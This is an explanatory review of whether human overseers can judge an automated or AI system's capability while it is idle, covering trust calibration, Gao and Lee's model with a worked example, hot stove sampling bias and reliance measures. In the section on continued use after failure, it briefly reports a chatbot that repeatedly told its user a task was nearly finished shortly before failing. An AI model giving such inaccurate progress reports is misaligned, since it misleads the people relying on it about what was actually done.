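# Whether human overseers can judge an AI system's capability while it is not in use

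## What does it mean to judge a system's capability while it is idle?

Automated systems do part of the work in control rooms, cockpits, cars and offices, but a person, the *overseer*, usually remains responsible for deciding whether the system should act and for correcting or stopping it. Whether the overseer lets the system act depends on how good they believe it is, and they often have to decide when it is not doing the task, such as before its first use or after someone has switched it off and taken over. How much the overseer can find out at such a moment depends on the system. Gao and Lee (2006) gave two examples in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. An air traffic controller can always watch how the radar is working, even while declining to accept its information, but a person can learn how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works only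 by using it.

### Capability, reliance and trust

*Capability* means how well a system would perform a given task if someone used it on that task now. A sorter that nobody has switched on therefore has a capability, just as a parked car has a top speed. Even when a system is running, operators do not see its capability directly but estimate it from the performance they observe. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* draws this point from experiments by de Vries and colleagues.

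Gao and Lee represent capability as a single quantity that covers how often faults occur and how well the system does the task under normal conditions. They concede that human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, had no standard concept of capability, that a single quantity is hard to estimate for a complex system, and that fault counts can mislead where outside disturbances affect performance. Describing capability at a specific task under specific conditions is safer.

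A system is *engaged* when it is performing the task, and *idle*, or not engaged, when it is off, standing by or overridden. The radar in the example counts as overridden while the controller disregards it, even though its antenna keeps turning.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the system do the task, whatever the person feels about it. *Trust*, as Lee and See (2004) define it in *Trust in automation*, is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place the two in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to engage it, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. So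 the fact that a system is idle is poor evidence of what its overseer thinks of it.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust or belief matches the system's actual capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and Lee and See connect it with misuse, where people rely on automation that cannot do the job. Distrust, or trust below capability, leads to disuse, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

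Calibration alone is a coarse measure, and Lee and See add finer ones. *Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a system goes from failing half the time to almost never failing, but the overseer's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. *Functional specificity* is how much trust attaches to particular functions and modes instead of to the whole system. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment, including changes that the situation causes.

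Suppose a system succeeds on 95 per cent of attempts in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog. If two days in seven are foggy and the system makes the same number of attempts every day, its overall success rate is 85 per cent. An overseer who expects 85 per cent every day is right about the average, but underestimates the system by 10 percentage points on clear days and overestimates it by 25 on foggy ones.

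### Which systems an overseer can watch without relying on them

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four types of automation, which correspond to four stages in human information processing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes the first, *information acquisition*, as gathering and registering data from several sources. *Information analysis* uses those data to infer the current state of the environment. *Decision selection* picks a course of action, and *action implementation* carries it out.

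Lee and See argue that types of automation differ greatly in how observable they are when nobody relies on them. Their example at one end is a system that cues potential targets on a display. A person can ignore the cues and still see whether they mark real targets. Their example at the other end is an automatic pump controller, which does nothing that anyone could observe while a person operates the pump.

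They give no examples for the middle of the range, but the same reasoning applies there. A diagnosis or recommendation can appear on a screen while the person decides without using it. The reasoning depends on whether the system's output can reach the overseer without taking effect in the world. This is normally possible for acquisition, analysis and advice, but not normally for physical action, because the action is itself the output.

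Gao and Lee distinguished two classes of automation. Information about capability is available for *mode-independent automation* whether or not it is engaged, but for *mode-dependent automation* only while it is engaged. The overseer of a mode-dependent system therefore gets *selective feedback*, meaning feedback only on the options they chose. *Interface transparency* is how accurately the interface conveys capability information when such information exists, so a mode-independent system with a poor display can still leave its overseer badly informed.

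Gao and Lee apply the same classes to human operators. An operator's skill at manual control can also be mode-dependent, since it shows only when the operator takes over. Someone who leaves everything to the automation may know the machine's capability well but have an outdated idea of their own, and they need to know both to choose between automatic and manual control.

The experiment against which Gao and Lee checked their model shows that the two classes depend on when operators can observe a system's capability and are not properties of the machine itself. The data came from a study Katrina See published in 2002, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant where automation could set two pump rates and a heater. This is action implementation, close to Lee and See's standard case of automation that nobody can observe without relying on it. Yet Gao and Lee treated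 it as mode-independent. Every four-minute trial began under automatic control, and capability stayed constant within a trial, so participants could see how the automation was doing before deciding whether to disengage it. Gao and Lee treated manual control in the same plant as mode-dependent, because operators learned about it only by taking over.

A system's class depends at least as much on how the work around it is arranged as on the system itself. The same controller would have belonged to the other class if the trials had begun under manual control, or if faults had appeared and cleared halfway through. Radar would change class in the opposite direction if someone unplugged it, because it would then display nothing.

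### Output that nobody can check

Overseers who see an AI system's output often cannot tell whether it is right, whereas the radar example assumes that a controller who sees the picture can. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules that New York courts and bar associations have set for lawyers' use of AI, distinguishes two kinds of error in machine-written legal drafts. Errors of commission appear in the text, such as an invented citation, a misquoted source or a misstated holding, and a lawyer can check these against the record. Errors of omission, such as a missing controlling authority or material fact, leave no sign in the text, so a lawyer can find them only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do.

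An overseer who cannot check a tool's drafts is in a worse position than one judging the photocopier. Anyone who uses the photocopier's sorter finds out how well it sorts, but a lawyer can use the drafting tool every day and learn little about what it leaves out. Output that the overseer can see but not check is not yet information about capability, whether the system is in use or idle. However, an overseer who is not relying on the tool may already be doing the task by hand, and can then compare the finished work with the tool's output if someone lets the tool run alongside.

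Benk and Sokol (2026) take the objection further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration requires someone who can judge whether the output is correct, and a reference point that doesn't change. They give the example of a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and is hurt. The tool's answer about which path is shorter can be checked, but at the time of choosing there was no answer to which path would avoid an injury. They add that an AI system may change its user's goals and preferences, which changes the standard the user judges it by.

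This is a fair limit on the concept. It doesn't apply to tasks that have a standard, such as sorting paper, holding a temperature or citing real cases. For open-ended decisions, the question "how capable is this system?" may need narrowing before an answer can be right or wrong.

### Engaged on one task, idle on another

A system can also be idle in the relevant sense while it is switched on. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operational state with a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities, and notes that automated systems will often have several. A phone in airplane mode is running with its radio off. A driving system may hold the car's speed all afternoon with its lane-keeping off. If an AI agent has answered questions all week but has not yet had to make a payment, nobody has directly seen how it would handle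 one.

Whether evidence about one function should carry over to another depends on what the two have in common. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in other controllers that were similar but functionally independent. That is sensible if the controllers really are independent, but it would be a mistake if they shared a faulty sensor. Williams argues that a lawyer using legal AI needs evidence about the specific tool on the specific task, not just evidence about AI tools in general or about the same tool on other tasks.

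### What the overseer may not know, and what can stand in for use

"Not knowing the capability" of an idle system covers several gaps, and they call for different evidence.

An overseer may not know whether the system can do the task at all. A single observed success is strong evidence that it can, and that evidence does not go out of date quickly.

The overseer may know that the system can do the task but not how well it would do it now. Bad weather and neglected maintenance both degrade automation. Lee and See also distinguish acute failures, after which capability returns to its old level (such as a maintenance fault that someone repairs), from chronic ones (such as a software bug). A system switched off after a failure may look the same whether the failure was acute or chronic.

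An overseer may also know how capable a system is in general without knowing where it fails. Learning where it fails takes many observations in varied conditions, or an understanding of the mechanism. This knowledge is a large part of a *mental model*, a person's working picture of what a system does, when it works and when it fails. The pattern of failures can matter more to people than their size. In the studies that Lee and See collect, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

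Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases. *Performance* is what the automation does, now and in the past: its reliability, predictability and ability. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Before a system has been used, an overseer has no first-hand evidence of its performance but can learn about its process and purpose from a manual, a training course or a conversation with the designer.

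Muir and Moray's experiments in 1996 found that faith was important to trust in automation early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. The psychologist Bonnie Muir had predicted the reverse, that trust would start from performance and reach something like faith only later, as it often does between people. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on what information is available and does not develop in fixed stages.

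Overseers usually have to see a system in use to get evidence of its performance, but they may also learn about it from other people who have used it, through reputation and gossip that may or may not be accurate. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, and gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

Knowing a system's purpose and process fills only some of the gaps in an overseer's knowledge. A statement of purpose helps the overseer judge whether the system can do the task at all, though its designers may not have achieved what they intended. Knowledge of process can suggest where the system will fail, and Lee and See allow that people can estimate performance from an understanding of the mechanism. Neither shows how well the system would do the task today, which is the hardest thing to learn while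 it is idle, even for an overseer who used it last month.

### How researchers measure calibration, and why agreement misleads

The oldest method is to ask people to rate their trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes Lee and Moray's experiment with a simulated juice plant, in which participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end of each of 60 trials over three days. Researchers who control the faults in such a plant know its capability and can check whether the ratings follow it. But a trust rating of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so ratings are better for telling whether trust has risen or fallen than whether it is too high or too low.

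Research on AI advice has moved towards measuring behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of *appropriate reliance*, meaning accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The review excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to the AI's answer.

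How often an overseer agrees with an AI system doesn't show how well the overseer can tell its correct advice from its errors. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two overseers each accept its advice 90 times. One accepts all the correct advice and rejects all ten errors. The other rejects ten cases at random, which on average means rejecting one error and nine correct answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in a way that separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person tells good advice from bad. Williams likewise asks for two rates, the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. Even so, Benk and Sokol find that researchers have used the number of times a user agrees with the AI to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate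 reliance.

Agreement has a second weakness. If a person would have given the same answer anyway, accepting the advice shows nothing about reliance. Many studies therefore record an answer before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that are then informative, all of them cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
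|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

Researchers turn these counts into proportions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) divides the cases of correct AI reliance by all cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. If there were 40 such cases and the person switched to the AI's answer in 30 of them, the score is 0.75. For cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the matching score is the share in which the person kept their answer.

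All of these behavioural measures require the AI to have given advice on the case. An idle mode-dependent system has given none, so the overseer has nothing to accept, reject or agree with. To measure calibration while the system is idle, a researcher has to ask the overseer for a prediction, such as how many of the next 20 batches the controller would process without a fault. The researcher then has to establish the true figure separately, by running the system out of the overseer's sight or by setting its faults in a simulation.

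## Why does not using a system keep people wrong about it?

An overseer who stops using a mode-dependent system also stops seeing how well it works. Lee and See describe a loop in which people are unlikely to use a system they don't trust, so they get little information about what it can do, and their trust is unlikely to grow. If a technician has since repaired the system, or if it was never as bad as it looked, the overseer does not find out.

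The feedback between trust and use can turn small differences between people into large ones. Two operators may trust an automatic controller almost equally, but only one trusts it enough to switch it on. That operator watches it work and comes to trust it more. The other controls the process by hand, gets no such evidence, and may come to trust it less. Lee and See think this could explain why people in the same experiment often differ so widely in their trust of the same automation.

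People do not always stop using an AI system after it fails. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that errors, even consequential ones, did not much change how people used AI if they also felt it let them do more. One participant's chatbot failed ten hours before a meeting with investors, after confirming several times that the task was nearly finished. She still valued it because she felt it had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80. People who keep using a system after a failure at least continue to get evidence about it.

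### Gao and Lee's equations

Gao and Lee turned Lee and See's loop into a model that can predict how long a wrong belief lasts and who escapes it, which the original loop could not. They started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of a choice, each moment of attention adds to their preference for one option, and they choose once the preference passes a threshold.

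Gao and Lee illustrate this with invented payoffs. Using automatic control gains 500 if manual control has a fault and loses 500 if the automation does. Using manual control gains 200 if the automation has a fault and loses 200 if manual control does. An operator who gives 60 per cent of their attention to a possible automation fault values automatic control at −100 and manual control at +40, so they lean towards manual by 140. If that share drops to 40 per cent, they lean towards automatic by the same amount.

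Decision field theory describes single decisions. An operator in a plant decides again and again, and each decision affects what they will see before the next one. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs about capability, which the model updates at every step. When the operator can observe the automation's capability, the rule is:

new belief = old belief + (1/b1) × (true capability − old belief)

When they cannot observe it, the rule is:

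new belief = old belief + (1/b0) × (initial belief − old belief)

When the operator has information about the system's capability, their belief closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the truth at each step. Without information, the true capability does not appear in the equation, and the belief drifts back towards what the operator thought before they had any experience. In the verbal loop, trust only fails to grow, but Gao and Lee go further and assume that recent experience fades and first impressions come back.

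The operator also has a belief about their own manual capability, which follows the same two rules. The two beliefs then feed into trust in the automation and *self-confidence*, the corresponding attitude towards one's own manual control:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief about the automation + noise

new self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × new belief about manual control + noise

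An operator's preference for automatic control is their trust in the automation minus their self-confidence. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ, and one working manually switches to the automation when it rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, operators stay in their current mode.

In the original theory, preference settles at the difference between the options, divided by s. Gao and Lee changed this so that preference settles at the difference itself. A fully informed operator with enough time therefore ends up with a preference that matches the real gap between automatic and manual control.

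### What the parameters mean

The parameter b1 represents interface transparency and is at least 1. When b1 is 1, the operator's belief about capability becomes correct in a single step. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators could barely sense gradual changes once b1 reached 100.

The parameter b0 sets how quickly the operator's belief returns to their initial belief when there is no information. At b0 = 1 it returns immediately, while at very large values the belief stays as it was after the last observation.

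The rate s, between 0 and 1, determines how fast trust and self-confidence follow beliefs. When s is low, trust lags behind what the operator already believes. The threshold θ is how far apart trust and self-confidence must be before the operator switches, and Gao and Lee expect it to be higher for important or risky decisions. The noise covers influences other than perceived capability, such as wandering attention. The last parameter, z, is the operator's initial preference, which reflects their general disposition, earlier working experience and what other people have told them.

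Whether information is available at all is an on-off variable separate from b1. With the automatic pump controller from the previous section, a clearer gauge lowers b1, so the operator learns faster while the controller runs the pump. Once the operator takes over by hand, the gauge no longer shows anything about the controller. The operator's belief then follows the rule for no information, which does not include b1, so improving the gauge makes no difference.

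The variable is always on for mode-independent automation. For mode-dependent automation, the operator's decision turns it on or off, which creates the loop in the equations.

### A worked example

This example omits the noise and sets b1 = 2, b0 = 50, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27. The operator's manual capability is 0.6, and their self-confidence stays at 0.6. The automation's capability has been 1.0, and the operator's belief and trust are also 1.0. Then a fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2. As soon as the operator switches to manual control, someone repairs the fault and the automation's capability returns to 1.0.

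The table follows an operator who can still see the automation's capability after taking over.

| Step | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Fault begins |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.25 | |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Switch to manual; repair |
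| 6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | −0.15 | |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.03 | |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.17 | |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.26 | |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.32 | Return to automatic |

Inertia is visible at step 2, when the operator already believes the automation is worse than they are but still trusts it as much as they trust themselves. They stop using it at step 5 and start again at step 10, five steps after the repair.

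Now suppose the automation is mode-dependent. Everything is the same up to step 5, but from then on the operator's belief moves only 2 per cent of the way towards their initial belief at each step. If their initial belief was 1.0, their belief rises from 0.23 to 0.30 by step 10, and their trust is still 0.29. They need 90 steps to return.

People return to using the system only if their initial belief in it exceeds 0.87, the sum of their self-confidence (0.6) and the threshold. If their initial belief was 0.6, and only good experience had raised their trust to 1.0 before the fault, they never return, because their trust climbs only towards 0.6.

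| After switching to manual | Initial belief | Steps until return |
|---|---|---|
| Capability visible, b1 = 2 | Any | 5 |
| Capability visible, b1 = 10 | Any | 19 |
| Capability hidden | 1.0 | 90 |
| Capability hidden | 0.9 | 156 |
| Capability hidden | 0.87 or lower | Never |

In the row for b1 = 10, the operator starts from the same state at step 5 but has a much poorer display. This delays the return but doesn't prevent it, because the operator's belief still moves toward the truth.

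After a fault, how long an operator avoids the automation depends on how optimistic they were at first and how quickly they forget the fault, not on the machine's current state. An operator who starts using it again after 90 steps therefore returns without knowing that the automation works. They would have returned at the same moment if nobody had repaired it, and would have stopped using it again within a few steps.

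Disuse can also last when the operator's belief is correct. If the repair had brought the automation only to 0.8, an operator with a perfect view of it would come to believe its capability was 0.8, trust it at 0.8, and still work manually at 0.6, because the difference of 0.2 is below the threshold. So a display can correct an operator's belief without changing what they do.

The "never" in the table holds only if the noise is left out. A threshold of 0.27 fits Gao and Lee's formula if the noise in trust and in self-confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1 (they print 0.1 as the variance, which would give a threshold of 0.85). With noise of that size, preference varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about 0.16. An operator whose belief has settled at 0.6 would then cross the threshold on roughly one step in twenty, see the automation working at 1.0, and stay with it. This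 is very unlikely soon after the fault, when it would take a swing of about four standard deviations. Operators therefore get out of the loop only by occasionally acting against their own judgement.

### How well the model fits people

The data came from the simulated juice pasteurisation plant described in the previous section. Twenty-four people took part over three days. One group heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the other heard unrelated noise. After training and some trials without faults, participants completed ten trials with growing faults in either automatic or manual control, then another such series on the third day. Half of them had the automation faults first.

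Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials and compared the share of time they spent in automatic control with the real participants' share. The model explained 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. Correlations between simulated and real trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for self-confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, and Gao and Lee attribute most of the discrepancy at the low end to one participant whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began.

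They used b1 = 2 for the informative sound and b1 = 10 for the noise, which is the expected order. But they chose these values partly by searching for a good fit, so the percentages show how well the model can describe these data, not how well it would predict new data.

The data are strong evidence for the threshold in Gao and Lee's model and weak evidence for inertia. Gao and Lee varied the parameters one at a time for the group that heard the sound and met manual faults first. Their chosen values gave a fit of 79 per cent. The fit fell to 6 per cent with no threshold and to 4 per cent with a threshold of 0.7, because participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode but did change modes between trials. Making the interface nearly opaque (b1 = 100) cut the fit to 35 per cent. A perfectly transparent interface raised it to 80 per cent, but they had ruled that out because the plant was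 not perfectly transparent. Removing inertia left the fit at 77 per cent.

The evidence is weakest on b0, the parameter that matters most for an idle system. Gao and Lee tried values of 1, 50 and ten billion. A value of 50 improved the fit by 5 per cent in one condition and not at all in the other three. The 90 steps in the worked example follow almost entirely from b0, so they are an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate of how long real operators stay away.

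One reason for the insensitivity is that every trial began in automatic control, so the plant's automation counted as mode-independent and the rule for beliefs without information applied only to the operator's own manual control. Giving the simulated operators a low initial belief in the automation, 0.2 instead of 1.0, hardly changed the fit, because they could see the automation and soon corrected their belief. Giving them an equally low initial belief in manual control reduced the fit from 77 per cent to 29, because operators who avoided manual control could not learn that they were good at it.

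Gao and Lee studied mode-dependent automation only in simulation. They kept manual capability constant and made the automation better than manual control except during faults. Reliance was the same for both types of automation until the fault ended. After that, simulated operators who could see the automation's capability went back to it, while those who could not were more likely to stay with manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments with people and not in others. That is plausible, but the simulation shows only what their equations imply.

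Two other models describe trust in people who are getting feedback, and neither has a separate rule for what happens to trust when feedback stops. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes an earlier equation by Lee and Moray, which predicts trust from the performance and faults of the plant in the current and previous trials. A later model by Guo and Yang adds to one running total after each success and to another after each failure, and assumes that the person learns the outcome immediately after every task.

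Missing information probably doesn't fully explain why people are slow to return to an option that has improved. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) found that people were slow to switch to an improving option even when they saw the outcomes of both options after every choice.

### Bad luck is enough

The operator in the worked example had good reason to stop using the automation, since it had fallen to 0.2. Their belief became wrong only when the automation recovered while they weren't using it. People can also end up wrong about a system that has never changed, because it happened to fail when they first tried it.

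People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what has not. They keep choosing an option they overestimate and so discover their mistake, but they stop choosing one they underestimate, so that mistake remains. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, since someone who has burnt themselves on a stove may avoid even cold stoves.

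Suppose a system succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and 100 people try it. Each quits if the first attempt fails and otherwise tries once more. On average, 30 people see a failure, quit, and put the success rate at zero. Another 49 see two successes and put it at 100 per cent, and the remaining 21 see one success and one failure and put it at 50 per cent. The average estimate is 59.5 per cent.

If everyone had tried twice, the average estimate would have been 70 per cent. It was 10.5 points lower because 30 people quit, 21 of whom would have succeeded on a second attempt and raised their estimate to 50 per cent. Each person correctly reports the success rate they saw, but the average is wrong because the decision to stop depended on the result.

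More use does not correct this if people still quit at the first failure. Suppose everyone uses the system until it fails once and then never uses it again. About three of the 100 now see ten or more successes, but every record ends with a failure, and the average estimate drops to about 48 per cent.

According to Denrell and March, the bias works especially against risky and new options. A variable system produces more misleading first impressions than a steady one, and a new tool may do badly at first just because its user is still learning to use it. They argue that this process alone can produce behaviour that looks like a dislike of risk or change. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of research on the idea, cites Dittmar and Duchin's finding that executives who had lived through a bankruptcy or another financial shock at an earlier employer later borrowed and invested less. This fits the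 explanation, although such executives might also have learnt something true about risk.

### Using a system less instead of giving it up

Overseers who lose confidence in a system often just use it less, for example by keeping it for easy jobs. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists even when some evidence still comes in.

In his main illustration, a learner observes an option whose payoffs vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner then averages all the observations. The expected result is −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative average.

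People stay wrong because early observations count for more in an average when fewer follow them. If the first two observations average +1 and ten more follow, averaging zero in expectation, the expected overall average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more follows, the expected overall average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but fewer observations follow the bad ones, so the errors they cause are corrected less.

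In general, if the learner takes k observations at first, then h more after a positive start or l more after a negative one, and σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, the average error is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

The error disappears when h equals l, as it does when a learner decides in advance how much to sample. It grows with the variability of the payoffs and shrinks as the samples get larger. Denrell also proved, without assuming a particular distribution, that the final average is too low in expectation whenever better first results lead to more observations.

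Denrell also examined learners who allow for how little evidence they have. These Bayesian learners begin with a correct idea of how good such options tend to be and revise it by the rules of probability, so small samples move them less. Averaged over many such learners, their beliefs are unbiased, but most individual learners still think their option is below average, although only half of the options are. With the same sampling plan of two, ten and one, the share who thought so was 53 per cent when the noise in the payoffs was moderate and 58 per cent when it was high.

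The two findings are compatible because the pessimists are less sure of their views. They have seen little evidence, so their beliefs stay near the average, while the optimists have seen more and can move further from it. A company that surveyed its overseers could find that their average opinion of its systems was exactly right, even though most of them were slightly too pessimistic and a minority had strongly favourable opinions.

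Using a disappointing system less can still be rational. Denrell points out that it would make no sense to complete a fixed number of trials of an option after the early ones had shown it to be much worse than the alternatives. Each further trial takes time and effort, and an overseer who already does the job well may gain little from finding out that a rejected system is slightly better than it seemed.

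### Why overestimates can last too

The discussion so far suggests that people should be too pessimistic about idle systems and roughly right about the ones they use, provided they watch the ones they use. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports experiments in which the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Lee and See infer that trust can keep growing even if the automation occasionally fails, because the operator is not looking when it does.

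Relying on a system is therefore different from checking it. An overseer who relies on a system all day but checks one result a week has hardly more evidence about it than one who does not use it. Denrell's theorem also covers this case, but the bias is in the opposite direction. If better first results lead to fewer observations, the final average is too high in expectation.

Suppose 100 overseers each check one result from the same system, which has a 70 per cent success rate, and check a second only if the first is wrong. Seventy overseers stop after one correct result and estimate the success rate at 100 per cent. Of the other 30, 21 find the second result correct and estimate 50 per cent, while nine find a second error and estimate zero. The average estimate is 80.5 per cent, as far above the true rate as the earlier average was below it.

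Gao and Lee's equations leave this possibility out. In them, information about capability is available whenever the automation is engaged, and b1 stays the same however much the operator trusts the automation. An operator who overrates running automation therefore always moves toward a correct view, at least on average. If b1 rose with trust, as Muir and Moray's result suggests it might, the correction would slow down most for the operators who most needed it.

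That result calls for some caution, because Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with students and did not reproduce another of its findings, that faith is the best predictor of overall trust. But other experiments that Lee and See review also suggest that people check reliable automation less. People with other tasks often missed its failures, as did experienced pilots, while people whose only task was to monitor it caught almost all of them. Lee and See also mention Moray's argument that infrequent monitoring can be the best policy, because it balances the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. An overseer who follows this policy will still sometimes have outdated beliefs about the system.

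Even an overseer who uses the system may not notice an error in time. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* describes a medical student who asked a chatbot for investment advice and realised only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed the mistake off, and it did not make him more cautious.

### What makes people try again

People sometimes deliberately try a system they distrust. Lee and See describe operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves. In the worked example above, such a trial would have replaced 90 steps of waiting with a few steps using the repaired automation.

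Others try it because someone else wants them to. *Hot Stove Effect* describes how friends and employers expose people to things they would have avoided, which breaks the negative bias. The procedure in the juice plant had a similar effect, because participants who had given up on the automation saw it again at the start of the next trial, whether they wanted to or not.

Colleagues can also tell each other what they have seen, but they may still not come to agree. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated team members who learnt about automation from their own experience and from conversations with each other. The simulated members' levels of trust did not converge over time, which matches data from human teams. They suggest structured debriefings or shared displays of how the automation is performing, particularly for long missions such as deep space exploration.

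Denrell and March found that the bias against options with a bad start also weakens when people adapt slowly or imprecisely, or recall their experience less reliably. However, these people are also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator with an initial belief of 1.0 and b0 = 1 forgets the fault at once and returns to the automation after three steps, two steps sooner than an operator who can see that it works. The forgetful operator returns just as quickly if the automation is still broken.

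## What do operators, drivers and pilots believe about automation they are not using?

Gao and Lee's model predicts that people soon return to repaired automation if they can still see its capability after switching it off, and stay away much longer if they can't. Two experiments from the 1990s resemble these cases. Victor Riley reported in 1994 that people promptly returned to automation once it was reliable again. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray introduced a fault into the pump of a simulated juice plant, and operators' trust did not fully recover after the pump improved.

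Observability could explain this difference, but neither experiment tested it. Lee and Moray asked operators to rate their trust, while Riley looked at whether people used the automation. These measures can diverge because someone can return to a system they trust less than before, as long as they still trust it more than themselves. The experiments also used different tasks and faults. To show that observability caused the difference, an experimenter would have to keep the plant, fault and repair the same and change only what operators can see of the controller after they take manual control.

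Incomplete recovery of trust is also weak evidence that operators could not see the repair. In the previous section's worked example, the operator who could see everything still had a trust of only 0.92 five steps after the repair, because trust lags behind belief. An experiment that stopped there would have recorded incomplete recovery even though the operator could see the repair.

Trust can also recover without any change in what people choose to use. *Trusting an algorithm can be a tricky and sticky thing* (Liang, Li and Newell, 2024) reports four experiments in which people compared an algorithm with a human expert. Explanations and information about relative performance raised trust in the algorithm. Learning of its shortcomings broke that trust, but the trust could be restored. Few people, however, changed their preference for the algorithm or the human in an everyday task such as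 driving a car. Gao and Lee's threshold would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed opinion about which jobs suit machines.

### Automation that improves in plain view

If hidden capability were the only obstacle, trust should rise when users watch automation improve. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. Participants identified the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with a recommendation from the automation. The automation's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another. In the second experiment, one group's automation improved from 70 to 100 per cent.

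Trust started high in the group whose automation got worse, and then declined. It also declined in the group whose automation improved from 50 per cent, even though these people received the system's recommendations as it improved. This agrees with the earlier finding that people are slow to switch to an improving option even when they see the outcomes of both options. Seeing a system improve may therefore not be enough for an overseer to trust it more after watching it fail half the time.

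The automation's reliability influenced trust more when participants' confidence in their own performance increased. One plausible reason is that people who trust their own judgment can check the automation's answers against theirs, while people who are unsure cannot tell whether they or the automation made the mistake when the answers differ. If so, seeing a system's output is most useful for judging it when the overseer could have done the task alone.

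### When feedback depends on the choice

Isolating the effect of selective feedback requires an experiment that gives some people feedback every time and others only after they have relied on someone or something. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) did this for trust between people, using a trust game in which a participant can keep a sum of money or send it to a stranger. Sending the money quadruples it, and the stranger then either splits the total equally or keeps it all.

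*The Trust Gap*, an account of the study by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, reports that the 120 participants each had €7.50, which grew to €30 if they sent it. They watched short videos of 56 people and decided whether to trust each one. On average they expected 52 per cent of these people to share the money, when 80 per cent actually would.

*Trust as a personal resource*, a later chapter by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes three groups of participants. The first never learned what the people in the videos had done, the second learned it only when they decided to send the money, and the third learned it after every decision. When participants estimated the share of trustworthy people again at the end, only the third group had corrected its pessimism.

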